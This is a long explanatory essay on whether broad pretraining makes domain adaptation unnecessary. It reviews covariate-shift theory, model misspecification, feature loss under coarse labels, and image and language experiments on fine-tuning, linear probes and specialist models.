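# Does Broad Pretraining Make Domain Adaptation Unnecessary?

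## The claim and what would count as evidence

Domain adaptation means adjusting a trained machine-learning model to the kind of data people will use it on. For instance, a hospital that buys a general speech recogniser might train it further on recordings of doctors dictating. In language processing, most developers since about 2018 have started from a large model that somebody else trained on very varied data, and similar practices have spread to images and other kinds of data. This has raised the question of whether domain adaptation is still worth doing. One popular answer is that it isn't, because training data that cover everything would already cover the hospital's recordings.

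### Basic terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to bring the outputs closer to the right answers on a set of examples. *Pretraining* is the long first stage, which uses large, general data and is not aimed at any particular use. Often no human has labelled these data. BERT, a language model from 2018, trained by filling in words hidden in ordinary sentences, and GPT-3, from 2020, trained by predicting the next word. Researchers call this self-supervision because the right answers come from the text itself. Image models sometimes train in a similar way and sometimes train on photographs with human labels such as "bird" or "truck".

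A *domain* is a kind of data with its own mix of inputs and its own relation between inputs and right answers. In *Transferability in Deep Learning*, Jiang, Shu and colleagues (2022) use the word more narrowly, for the mix of inputs alone, and call the relation between inputs and answers the task. The distinction matters because either can change without the other. The *target task* is the task, with its data, on which people will finally use and judge the model. *Transfer* is the gain, possibly negative, on the target task from what the model learned on other data.

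A network can be divided into two parts. The larger part turns an input x into a list of numbers, called features and written φ(x). The last layer takes a weighted sum of the features, and that sum decides the answer. In *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) write the whole network as f(x) = γᵀφ(x), where γ contains the weights of the last layer. If one feature is large for pictures with a hooked beak, a hawk detector needs little more than a heavy weight on that feature.

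A *linear probe* takes the least compute of the ways to train a pretrained model for a target task. It freezes φ and fits only a new γ on target examples. It is also a useful diagnostic because it can succeed only where the frozen features already separate the right answers from the wrong ones. *Fine-tuning* continues to train the pretrained weights on target data, usually examples with answers. *Continued pretraining* needs no answers because it keeps the original objective, such as filling in hidden words, and applies it to text or images from the target domain. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes continued pretraining on a whole domain, such as millions of biomedical papers, from continued pretraining on the much smaller set of unlabelled text that belongs to one task.

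*Prompting* leaves the model's weights unchanged. The user describes the task in the input, and the model continues the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, distinguishes three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, such as "Translate English to French", and the word to translate. One-shot and few-shot prompts add one or several worked examples, such as "sea otter" followed by "loutre de mer".

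### Where the claim comes from

Supporters of the claim argue that broad pretraining data already covers specialist domains. Meher (2026) makes this argument in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, a guide for political scientists who want to classify reports of violent conflict. BERT was trained on about 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while ModernBERT, a general model of the same family from late 2024, was trained on 2 trillion, about 600 times as many. Meher reasons that this much web text inevitably includes a good deal of war reporting and policy analysis, which weakens one of the main reasons for building a separate model of conflict text. Extended to every subject, the argument becomes what Yang and colleagues call the folklore of the field, that an enormous model trained on "everything" will have essentially all useful features.

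Yang and colleagues attribute the folklore to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), the Stanford report that coined the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The attribution is only half fair. The report describes a goal of "domain completeness", which means finding a training objective that a model can master only by acquiring capabilities useful across the domain. Predicting the next word, for example, might require some grasp of sentiment and translation. But the report presents this only as a goal, and adds that nobody can say in advance which objectives achieve it, or how to measure the full breadth of what a model can do.

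"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" says nearly the opposite of the folklore that broad pretraining makes adaptation unnecessary. It uses the word "foundation" because such a model is "itself incomplete", and it rejects "general-purpose model" partly because that name hides the need for adaptation. Its summary calls foundation models unfinished and says that people generally should not use them directly, though its chapter on adaptation says only that some applications require adaptation. It also warns that very diverse pretraining data can sometimes hurt performance in a specialised domain, and it leaves open when continued pretraining helps.

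Bommasani and colleagues count a prompt as adaptation, so by their definition anyone who types an instruction into GPT-3 has adapted it. A reader who takes "no adaptation needed" to mean "no training needed" can therefore agree with their report about the facts and still seem to contradict it.

The most ambitious recent statement of the claim also includes adaptation. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) borrow a distinction from Aristotle to argue that a pretrained model already holds the expertise for a task "in potentiality", and that adaptation merely moves the model into a state where it uses that expertise. The change they propose is very small. They add one vector at each layer, the same for every input. But they learn that vector from examples of the task, so their thesis that the capacity is already there does not imply that the model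 is ready to use as it stands.

### Three claims under one name

"Pretraining makes adaptation unnecessary" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it do not always mean the same one.

The first and narrowest version of the claim is that *alignment methods*, which are what "domain adaptation" meant in its older sense, no longer help when the starting point is a large pretrained vision model. ("Alignment" here does not mean aligning AI with human values.) These methods are for cases where an engineer has labelled data from a source domain but only unlabelled data from the target domain. In work on self-driving cars, the source may be synthetic street scenes, which are labelled automatically during rendering, and the target may be real photographs taken from a car. A simple method trains a model on the synthetic scenes, uses it to guess labels for the photographs, and trains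 a new model on both sets. More refined methods give less weight to uncertain guesses or train the model to produce similar features for both domains. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025) examine this version of the claim in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*

A stronger version of the claim is that the general model needs no further training on target data, labelled or unlabelled, only a decent prompt if it accepts prompts.

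The remaining version of the claim is that nobody needs to build specialist models any more. These are models whose pretraining or later training aimed at one domain, such as BioBERT for biomedical text, LegalBERT for law and ConfliBERT for armed conflict. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark of language models for education, states the claim cautiously, saying that a stronger general model "may absorb most of what specialization was meant to add" where much of a domain's content is public and already in the pretraining data.

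One of these can be unnecessary while another is still needed. If fine-tuning on synthetic street scenes alone works as well as the best alignment method, but fine-tuning on labelled photographs from real streets works better than both, then alignment methods are unnecessary but training on target data is still needed. Similarly, if a general model matches ConfliBERT after fine-tuning but falls well short without it, only the fine-tuning is necessary. The reverse is also possible. If pretraining has discarded a feature that the target task requires, and a modest amount of further training cannot restore it, the adapted model will be no better than the original. Further training would then be useless, and a specialist trained on the domain from the start may be needed because it could outperform both.

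Only one implication is safe. Alignment methods train on target inputs, so if no training on target data helps, they do not help either.

### Refinements

Some targets lie plainly outside the pretraining data. Nobody would expect a model trained on English text to work on satellite images. The more interesting target is a *refinement*, a finer-grained domain within the pretraining domain.

Refinements take two forms. In the first, the inputs stay the same and the labels get finer, as when a model trained to label photographs "bird" must name the species. In the second, the inputs narrow, as when a model trained on web text must read cardiology notes. Gururangan and colleagues draw the second form as a small region inside a larger one. One of their data sets, on relations between chemicals and proteins, consists of abstracts of recent, high-impact articles from hand-picked categories of a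 biomedical database, so it covers a small and rather unusual part of biomedical writing.

Refinements are awkward for the sceptic because the usual explanation for why adaptation helps is that the target looks unlike the training data. In a refinement, the target does not obviously look different, since the birds were already in the training photographs. If adaptation still helps, the sceptic needs another explanation.

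Refinements are just as awkward for the supporter, who infers that what was in the data is also in the features. That inference can fail. A network can discard every difference between a robin and a wren and still predict the label "bird" equally well. And if cardiology notes make up one document in a million, even large errors on them barely change the average error that pretraining reduces. The supporter can reply to the first point that self-supervised training doesn't rely on coarse labels. Bommasani and colleagues note that a model that must predict parts of its own input may end up with richer features than one trained on a limited set of labels. Experiments are still needed to determine whether those features include the ones that separate species.

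It is also not entirely clear what counts as "in the data". Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, point out that clinical notes differ from published medical articles in form, content and language, with more jargon and more grammatical errors. The web has a lot of text about cardiology but probably far fewer real cardiology notes. A supporter of the claim who counts the general text as coverage of the notes is relying on transfer from one kind of text to the other.

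### Comparisons that could settle it

Each version of the claim needs its own comparison, and the comparisons are easy to spoil.

A natural way to test whether a general model needs further training is to compare it with its own adapted copy. The two share an architecture, a size and a pretraining history, so any difference comes from the adaptation. Jeong and colleagues compare medical models with the exact general models they were built from. They choose the prompt for each model separately, because a prompt that suits one may handicap the other, and they use resampling to check whether a difference could be due to chance. Less careful designs are common. In one case they cite, the developers of a medical model fine-tuned it on a set of exam questions and then compared it with a competing model that was only prompted.

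Testing alignment methods requires a variant with three runs from the same pretrained model. Englert and colleagues fine-tune the first on labelled source data only, the second on the same data plus unlabelled target images, and the third on labelled target data as a reference for what is achievable. The gap between the first two measures how much alignment improves performance, and the gap between either of them and the third measures how much target labels would still improve it.

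Testing the claim about specialists means comparing a general model with a specialist one, and this comparison has the worst confounds. If a very large general model beats a small medical one, breadth may have had less to do with it than size. A difference in age is easier to miss. Meher compares ModernBERT, fine-tuned on a database of terrorist incidents, with ConfliBERT, an earlier model with domain pretraining. ModernBERT has both a newer architecture and far more general data, so a tie could mean that breadth has replaced specialisation or only that 2024 engineering has made up for the lack of it. Meher chose the newer model to give fine-tuning its best chance, which is reasonable in a guide for practitioners, who need to know which model works, not why. Testing the claim about breadth, though, requires two models of the same design, size and training budget that differ only in their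 data, and such pairs are rare because they are expensive.

Undisclosed pretraining data also make comparisons harder to interpret. Jeong and colleagues warn that a general model may already have trained on the articles later used to adapt it. If so, a tie between the general and adapted models would support the literal claim that broad coverage is enough, but a hospital could learn little from it about notes that never left its servers.

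The last comparison is with a *directly trained model*, one trained from scratch on target data alone. It shows whether pretraining helped at all, but researchers often leave it out. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) criticize a "comparison echo chamber" in which developers of large pretrained models for genomics, satellite images and time series test them mainly against one another. They propose choosing, tuning and training an architecture using only data from the target task, with as much care as developers put into the large model.

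When a pretrained model is compared with one trained from scratch on the target domain, the amount of target data can decide the result in advance. A network trained from scratch on fifty labelled photographs will almost certainly do worse than the pretrained model, but with fifty million it could well do better. A curve across data sizes is therefore much stronger evidence than a comparison at a single size, which shows little. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the total should also include examples used to choose an adaptation method, so a "zero-shot" prompt that somebody selected by trying dozens on a labelled set has in fact used target data.

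Yang and colleagues set aside data scarcity by assuming that the directly trained model has unlimited target data. They ask whether a linear probe on features learned from a broad mixture that includes the target can match that model, and they construct a small example in which it cannot.

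## Theory: when a model of the whole is also best for a part

Before large pretrained models existed, statisticians had already asked when a model fitted to a whole population is also the best available model for one part of it. The answer depends mostly on whether the model is flexible enough to represent the truth.

Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs differs between the source and target domains, but any given input has the same right answer in both (or the same probability of each answer, where the answer is uncertain). Cardiology notes within web text are a case of covariate shift if a sentence means the same thing in a note as elsewhere. Switching to finer labels is not covariate shift, because the right answer for the same input changes from "bird" to "wren". A model is *well-specified* if some setting of its weights gives exactly the true relation between inputs and answers,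 and *misspecified* otherwise.

### When the model can represent the truth

The result most favourable to broad pretraining comes from Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. They study ordinary maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the observed answers most probable. Pretraining by next-word prediction works on the same principle. The method uses n labelled source examples and ignores the target completely. Ge and colleagues prove that if the model is well-specified and n is large enough, the method's extra error on the target, beyond that of the true weights, is of the order of

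Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the source and target. Roughly, I_S⁻¹ measures how uncertain each weight remains after training on the source data, and I_T measures how much an error in each weight increases the loss on the target. The proof also shows that maximum likelihood is minimax optimal up to a constant, so no other method can reduce the worst-case error by more than a constant factor.

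A shift can still increase the amount of source data needed. In linear regression with 100 inputs, where source and target differ only in where the inputs are centred, the trace is 100 plus the squared distance between the centres. Moving the target 30 units away raises the trace from 100 to 1,000, so reaching the same accuracy takes ten times as much source data. The best way to use that data is still to fit it as if there were no shift.

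The lower bound applies even to a method that knows the target's mix of inputs exactly, so in this setting alignment methods can't use unlabelled target data to reduce the error by more than a constant factor. The theorem doesn't cover methods that use labelled target examples. However, the error goes to zero as n grows, so with enough pretraining data those labels could reduce it by almost nothing.

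The result then depends entirely on the assumption that the model is well-specified. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models nearly satisfy this assumption because they have so many parameters.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

A small example shows what happens when the assumption fails. Suppose that y = x² and that x is uniform between 0 and 1. The best straight line is x − 1/6, with a mean squared error of about 0.0056. If the target is only the slice between 0.9 and 1, that line's error there is about 0.015, nearly three times its average over the full range. The best line for the slice alone, roughly 1.9x − 0.902, has an error of about 0.0000006.

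The training data included the slice, and x determines y there in the same way as everywhere else. More data from the whole interval wouldn't help, since x − 1/6 is already the best line for that interval. But if the model also has a quadratic term, the broad fit is exactly x², so its error is zero on every slice and adaptation gains nothing.

The standard remedy for a misspecified model is importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each source example by how much more common that input is in the target. In the example, the weight is 10 inside the slice and 0 outside it, so weighting discards nine-tenths of the data. This does no harm if the answers are free of noise, but if they have noise with a standard deviation of 1, a line fitted to n examples from the slice has an expected extra error of about 2/n, so it needs about 130 examples to beat the broad line. *Handling covariate shift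 by model averaging* (2026) makes the general point that the best amount of weighting depends on the severity of the shift, the noise and the degree of misspecification, none of which is known in advance.

Ge and colleagues give a more extreme example. The curve is again x², plus noise, but the source inputs cluster around −10, the target inputs cluster around +10, and the model is a line through the origin. The source data give a slope of about −10, so the model predicts roughly −100 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. Weighting would find the right slope with infinite data, but it is hopeless in practice because a source example near +10 would lie twenty standard deviations from the centre of the source distribution. Their finite-sample guarantee for weighting therefore requires a limit on the weights, and their proof that weighting is minimax optimal covers only certain specially constructed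 cases.

If a part lies inside the whole and makes up a share p of the data, its average error can be at most 1/p times the overall average. This bound gives some protection when p is one-tenth and practically none when p is one in a million. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces the term "misspecification amplification" for this effect, and includes a construction in which two models have the same training error but one has its errors concentrated in the target region. Because their training errors are equal, ordinary training does not favor the model that does better in that region.

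### How much a limited model learns about a small domain

A large network is far more flexible than a line, but it also has far more to fit. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, tested how much of a small domain a language model learns. They invented biographies, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed them into web text. They trained models on the mixture and asked them to complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

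A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from 320,000 biographies that made up 20% of its training text, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Its accuracy began to rise only when the share passed 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy at a 30% share and 80% accuracy at a 40% share.

Gu and colleagues explain the jump as a knapsack problem. A model with limited capacity minimizes its average loss by storing whatever reduces loss most per unit of capacity. The patterns of ordinary web text come up constantly, so they fill a small model first. By this argument, the model learns only facts whose frequency exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/M^(α+1), where M is the model's capacity and α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. The theory predicted an exponent of about 1.28, and the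 experiments gave 1.15, which means a model ten times larger can learn facts about fourteen times rarer. Three families of public models (Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2) followed the same general pattern on questions drawn from Wikipedia, with larger models answering questions about more obscure subjects.

These results are evidence against the claim that a model learns whatever is in its data, though the claim may hold better for larger models because the threshold falls with scale. The biographies are also an unusually hard case, because they are random facts that the theory assumes share no information with the web text. A cardiology note shares its grammar and much of its vocabulary with other writing, so the threshold probably matters more for a domain's isolated facts than for its general style.

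A model near the threshold can learn more from a smaller dataset. When Gu and colleagues discarded 44% of the biographies, so that each remaining one appeared more often, the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy rose from almost zero to about 40%.

### When the right answer depends on the domain

Capacity doesn't help when the same input has different correct answers in different domains. "MI" means Michigan in a postal address and myocardial infarction (a heart attack) in a cardiology note. Suppose 99% of the MIs in the training data mean Michigan, and the model's only input is those two letters. A perfectly trained broad model will give Michigan a probability of 99%. That is correct for the mixture, but the model's top prediction will be wrong every time in the cardiology ward.

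In general, the best broad prediction is an average over domains:

P(y | x) = Σⱼ P(j | x) · P(y | x, j)

Here P(y | x, j) is the right answer within domain j, and P(j | x) is the probability that the input x came from that domain. If the input makes the domain clear, P(j | x) is close to 1 for that domain and the average is practically the specialist's answer. Suppose "MI" can mean heart attack or Michigan, with odds of 1 to 99, and the words "chest pain" are a thousand times as common around the first meaning as around the second. Seeing "chest pain" raises the odds of a heart attack to about 10 to 1. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise them to about 10,000 to 1.

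So a broad model with enough context can match a specialist even where domains disagree, and a user may be able to provide that context by naming the domain in the prompt. But sometimes the input doesn't show which convention applies. If two hospitals assign different billing codes to identical notes, someone has to tell the model which hospital the notes come from, or train it on that hospital's records.

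### What a classical bound implies about coverage

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bring these considerations together in one inequality. For any classifier h in a given class of models,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

with a further term for sampling error that shrinks as unlabelled data accumulate. The terms ε_S and ε_T are the error rates on the source and target. The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest difference, between the two domains, in how often any two models of the class disagree. In practice Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Finally, λ is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single model in the class can reach.

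Better pretraining lowers the source error, but breadth doesn't necessarily lower the divergence. If the target makes up a share p of the source, it follows from the definition that the divergence is (1 − p) times the divergence between the target and the rest of the source. Making the target half of the data therefore halves the divergence, but including it as one document in a million leaves the divergence practically unchanged. When the target's share is that small, the divergence is low only if the rest of the data resembles the target, and most of a broad corpus doesn't resemble a specialized target such as cardiology notes.

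More varied data can't remove λ. Suppose again that the input is just "MI", and that 1% of the source is from cardiology. A model that always answers "Michigan" has an error of 0.01 on the source and 1 on the target. One that always answers "heart attack" has an error of 0.99 on the source and 0 on the target. The lower total is 0.99, so λ is 0.99 and the bound is almost useless. Raising the proportion of cardiology text would reduce λ, unlike adding other kinds of text, but it means choosing training data to suit the target. Longer inputs or a more flexible class of models can also reduce λ.

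This is only an upper limit on the error, so a large value doesn't prove that a broad model will fail. The quadratic fit had no error on its slice, no matter how easy it was to tell the slice from the rest. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews, training on one kind of product and classifying clothing reviews as positive or negative. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance from clothing alone was above one half, the error rate of random guessing. Still, more distant products gave higher errors, as the theory predicts.

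They also asked how to weight source data against a small set of labelled target data. For a linear model with 1,600 word features and a divergence typical of the reviews, the weighting that minimises their bound gives the source zero weight once there are about 3,130 target examples, even if the source data are infinite. Past that point, bias from the source adds more error than the extra data remove. However, the analysis assumes that one fixed class of models trains on both sets at once, and it leaves out reusable features, the main thing people want from pretraining.

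### Features that training throws away

The counterexample by Yang and colleagues is about exactly those features. Their network can compute only two, φ₁ and φ₂, and the data consist of four points. The points (+1, 0) and (−1, 0) have the label "plus", and (0, +1) and (0, −1) have the label "minus". There are four distributions over these points:

- Part 1 has half its examples at (+1, 0) and a quarter at each minus point.
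- Part 2 has half at (−1, 0) and a quarter at each minus point.
- Part 3 has half at (0, +1) and a quarter at each plus point.
- Part 4 has half at (0, −1) and a quarter at each plus point.

Within each part alone, a threshold on a single feature classifies every point correctly. In the mixture, however, no straight line separates the two plus points from the two minus points. The best linear classifier misclassifies only the point with the least weight.

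Suppose the parts have weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Then (+1, 0) has 30% of the examples, the two minus points have 25% each, and (−1, 0) has 20%. The classifier misclassifies (−1, 0) and predicts "plus" whenever φ₁ is above 0.5. This rule doesn't use φ₂, so a network with a bias toward few features will not keep φ₂. A linear probe on any of the parts can then use only φ₁.

| Part | Weight in mixture | Broad model as it is | After a linear probe | Directly trained model |
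|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 75% | 75% | 100% |

On part 2 the broad model is no better than chance, and the probe corrects it completely by reversing the sign of φ₁. On parts 3 and 4 the minus examples are at φ₁ = 0 with plus examples on both sides, so no single threshold can separate them and the probe doesn't improve on the broad model. Adaptation is therefore necessary on part 2 but doesn't help on parts 3 and 4, even though the pretraining data included all three.

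Yang and colleagues prove that a feature correlated with the answer in one part stays correlated with it in almost every mixture, so the mixture doesn't hide the lost feature. In their account, the model loses that feature, φ₂, because it no longer reduces the training error once the model has φ₁.

### Do real networks lose features this way?

Their main evidence is an experiment by Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*. Zhang and Bottou separately trained four copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network with about 23.5 million weights, on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They then joined the four sets of features and fitted a linear probe for iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plant and animal species. They compared the joined copies with one wider network of the same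 total size. The two did about equally well on ImageNet (78.15% against 77.58%), but on iNaturalist the four copies reached 46.55% and the single network 37.34%. The extra copies could not have added so much if one training run had collected all the useful features.

About half of the gain comes from the divided architecture itself rather than from separate training. When Zhang and Bottou trained the four-part network as a single model, it reached 41.89%. In that joint run, nearly all of the network's performance came from one of the four parts. A probe on that part scored 74% on ImageNet, while no other part reached 10%.

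Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with training compute held roughly fixed. One ResNet-50 trained for 450,000 steps reached 33.7% on iNaturalist. Together, four trained for 100,000 steps each reached 42.9%, and five trained for 80,000 steps each reached 46.2%. The four networks took no more compute to train than the single network, but together they are four times as large and need about four times as much compute to run.

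The supposed bias toward few features also has some independent support. Zhang and Bottou found that weight decay, a common technique that pushes weights toward zero during training, raised a small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image set, from 91.4% to 94.9%. But when they probed the same network on the finer task of CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, weight decay had lowered accuracy from 49.7% to 29.2%.

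Two other assumptions are less likely to hold. Yang and colleagues concede that transfer would be trivial if the network had fitted the whole mixture with no training error, but say this rarely happens in practice. Language models never reach zero loss, but part of that loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict every next word. By the theorem of Ge and colleagues, unavoidable noise does not harm a well-specified model. The error that matters is the loss above that minimum, which is hard to measure.

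In the four-point example, all the avoidable error comes from the linear last layer. The rule "plus if φ₁ is far from zero in either direction" is right on all four parts and needs only φ₁, so any adaptation that can learn a nonlinear boundary would reach 100%. Yang and colleagues rule this out by treating fine-tuning as linear. If fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, the new output is approximately the old output plus a weighted sum of the network's gradients, one for each weight. Fine-tuning then amounts to a linear probe on a much larger set of features. They then assume that the same conflict can arise among those features, which is possible but doesn't follow from the approximation.

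Full fine-tuning does change the picture, as Zhang and Bottou's results on iNaturalist show:

| Pretrained on ImageNet | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 37.91% | 64.19% |
| One wider network, four times the size | 37.34% | 66.72% |
| Four copies, joined and then fine-tuned together | 46.55% | 64.54% |
| Four copies, fine-tuned separately and then joined | – | 68.42% |

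The 9-point advantage under a probe becomes a 2-point deficit under ordinary fine-tuning, and an advantage of less than 2 points if each copy is fine-tuned separately. Fine-tuning either recovered most of what the probe missed or learned it afresh from the iNaturalist labels.

The gap also depends on the pretraining. Zhang and Bottou ran similar probes on networks trained without labels on a billion Instagram images. Three networks with a total of 1.06 billion weights scored 47.18% on iNaturalist, while a single network with 1.27 billion scored 46.91%. This comparison is looser because the three networks differed in size, but it suggests that the loss comes mostly from training on a fixed list of labels.

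These image experiments all go from one data set to another, so none directly tests the situation in the theory, where the mixture contains the target. Yang and colleagues also cite genomics models that do worse than directly trained networks, but an experiment they take from Kirichenko and colleagues is a closer test. Each image combines a handwritten digit with a second picture, and the task is to classify the second picture. In the pretraining data the digit agrees with the right answer 99% of the time, and in the target data it is uninformative. If the digit and the answer each take two values, the pretraining data is equivalent to a mixture of 98% images where they always agree and 2% images from the target itself. After pretraining on this data, a linear probe on target data reached 94% when the second picture was an item of clothing, compared with 97% for a directly trained network.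 When the second picture was a photograph of an object, the probe reached 81% and the directly trained network 90%.

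## Experiments on finer labels: does a model trained on "bird" know the species?

An experiment can measure how much of a finer distinction a network learns from coarser labels. The experimenter takes photographs with fine labels, merges the labels into broader groups, trains a network on the groups, and tests the network on the original labels. The photographs stay the same, so the target is a refinement in the strict sense.

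### Merging ImageNet's labels

Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) ran this experiment in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog. They merged these into 127 broad classes using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. They then trained AlexNet, a standard image network at the time, on all the photographs with only the broad labels.

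Huh and colleagues tested the network by finding each photograph's nearest neighbour in feature space and checking whether the two belonged to the same original class. They counted only classes that the merging had removed. For a photograph of a macaque, the match was correct only if the neighbour was also a macaque, even though the network had not been trained on that label. Accuracy was about 15% lower than for the same network trained on all 1,000 classes, a smaller drop than they had expected.

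The coarse labels hurt performance less on other tasks. After fine-tuning, the 127-class network scored 55.5 on an object-detection benchmark with 20 kinds of object, compared with 58.3 for the 1,000-class network and 41.3 for one with no pretraining. As labels became coarser in a second series of merges, accuracy again fell faster on ImageNet's own fine classes than on outside tasks. A model can therefore do well on general transfer benchmarks even if it has lost much of the fine detail.

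### Why detail within a class can disappear

Separating two photographs that share a label does not lower a classifier's loss. For one photograph, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to the features φ is

∂L/∂φ = Σ_c (p_c − y_c) γ_c

p_c is the network's probability for class c, y_c is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and γ_c holds the last layer's weights for class c. The label enters only through y_c, which is identical for a robin and a wren if both are labeled "bird". The factors p_c − y_c add up to zero, so at any step K classes can push the features in at most K − 1 independent directions, which means one direction for two classes and up to 126 for 127 classes. If robins differ from wrens in some other direction, the labels do nothing to preserve the difference, and weight decay may shrink it.

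A model trained on coarse labels can still represent differences between species, because separating 127 kinds of object takes many features, and some of them will also vary between species. This probably explains why AlexNet retained so much of that information.

How much survives also depends on training settings that hardly affect the original task. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared 16 networks on 12 image datasets. Four settings, including two common techniques against overfitting, changed ImageNet accuracy by less than 1%. Yet for classifiers trained on the frozen features, these settings mattered about as much as using the best network instead of the worst. The effect was minor when all the weights were fine-tuned, which matches Zhang and Bottou's results on iNaturalist.

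### Common and rare features

*Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) and *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) offer a theory of which features a model misses when trained on coarse labels. In their example, ear shape is a common feature that distinguishes cats from dogs in most photographs. Each breed also has its own features, such as its coat, but if there are ten equally common cat breeds, a given breed's coat appears in only a tenth of the cat photographs.

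A network that has learned ear shape already classifies nearly every photograph correctly, so p_c − y_c is close to zero and there is little pressure to learn about coats. With breed labels, the network can't use ear shape to distinguish two breeds of cat that have the same ears, so the loss stays high until it learns something about coats.

Hong and colleagues prove a version of this for a two-layer network. In their model, an image is a collection of patches. Some patches contain the feature common to the class, some contain a feature specific to the subclass, and the rest are noise. "Hard" test images lack the common feature, as a close-up of fur lacks ears, and contain faint traces of the wrong class. A network trained on ordinary images with coarse labels reaches very small error on ordinary test images, but its error on hard ones stays above a fixed level for any practical length of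 training. With fine labels, both errors become very small.

They tested the idea on 500,000 photographs from iNaturalist. The final task was always to sort organisms into 11 broad groups, and only the labels used in pretraining varied:

| Number of pretraining labels | Error on the 11 groups after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 11 | 5.25% |
| 13 | 5.40% |
| 51 | 5.10% |
| 273 | 4.83% |
| 1,103 | 4.79% |
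| 4,884 | 4.82% |
| 6,485 | 4.84% |

Hong and colleagues describe the curve as U-shaped, with error rising again when labels are too fine. For this network, ResNet-34, that rise is only 0.05 points, about the size of the variation between runs. It is clearer for the larger ResNet-50, whose error rises from 4.20% at 1,103 labels to 4.33% at 6,485. When every photograph had its own label, ResNet-34's error was 6.54%. Splitting the groups at random also gave a higher error than not splitting them, so finer labels help only if they follow real visual differences.

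The theorem and the iNaturalist experiment both go from fine labels to coarse ones, the reverse of testing a "bird" network on species. They still suggest that if coarse labels leave a network with only a weak response to a breed's coat, a linear probe on its frozen features will have little information for telling breeds apart. The theory probably overstates the problem, though, because it assumes that common and rare features are completely unrelated, and Huh and colleagues found that much fine detail survived. It is also a weak guide to fine-tuning on species labels, since those labels could teach the network the missing features.

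Another of their experiments comes closer to the case at issue, although they present it as part of the same fine-to-coarse study. They pretrained a vision transformer on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 12.7 million photographs, with labels at several levels of detail. They then fine-tuned it on the standard ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes:

| Number of pretraining labels | Accuracy on 1,000 classes after fine-tuning |
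|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.51% |
| 5,995 | 81.28% |
| 2,281 | 80.26% |
| 519 | 77.53% |
| 160 | 75.53% |
| 38 | 72.75% |
| No pretraining on ImageNet-21k | 77.91% |

The rows with 519 labels or fewer go from coarse pretraining labels to finer target labels. The network pretrained on 38 labels saw about ten times as many photographs as the directly trained one and then trained on all the same fine labels, but it scored five points lower. Because of the cost, Hong and colleagues pretrained each version only once, and they took the directly trained score from another paper. Differences of a point could therefore be chance, but the ten-point spread between 38 and 21,843 labels almost certainly isn't. Every pretraining run used the same photographs, so coverage of the inputs cannot explain that spread.

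### Many cars, few kinds of car

Kornblith and colleagues found a natural example of the same problem. ImageNet has 12,455 training photographs of cars, more than the 8,144 in the training set of Stanford Cars, a benchmark for identifying a car's make, model and year. But ImageNet's cars are in only ten classes, such as "sports car", while Stanford Cars has 196.

Pretraining on ImageNet added almost nothing to the final accuracy on Stanford Cars or FGVC Aircraft, which has 100 types of aircraft. The best network, Inception v4, reached 93.3% on Stanford Cars when pretrained and fine-tuned, and 92.7% when trained from scratch. On FGVC Aircraft, the scores were 89.0% and 88.8%.

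Across the 12 datasets, fine-tuning a pretrained network took on average about one-seventeenth as many steps as training from scratch to get close to its best accuracy. Pretraining also helped when target photographs were scarce, but on FGVC Aircraft the network trained from scratch caught up at only 16 photographs per class.

### Training without category labels

These experiments used networks trained on a fixed list of categories, but many current image models learn differently. *Grafit Learning Fine Grained Image Representations With Coarse Labels* (Touvron, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) tested an intermediate approach that kept the coarse labels and added a self-supervised objective, which treats each photograph as distinct from all others. Features that separate a robin from a wren do lower the loss under such an objective. The combination retrieved images of the same fine category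 significantly better than methods that relied on the coarse labels.

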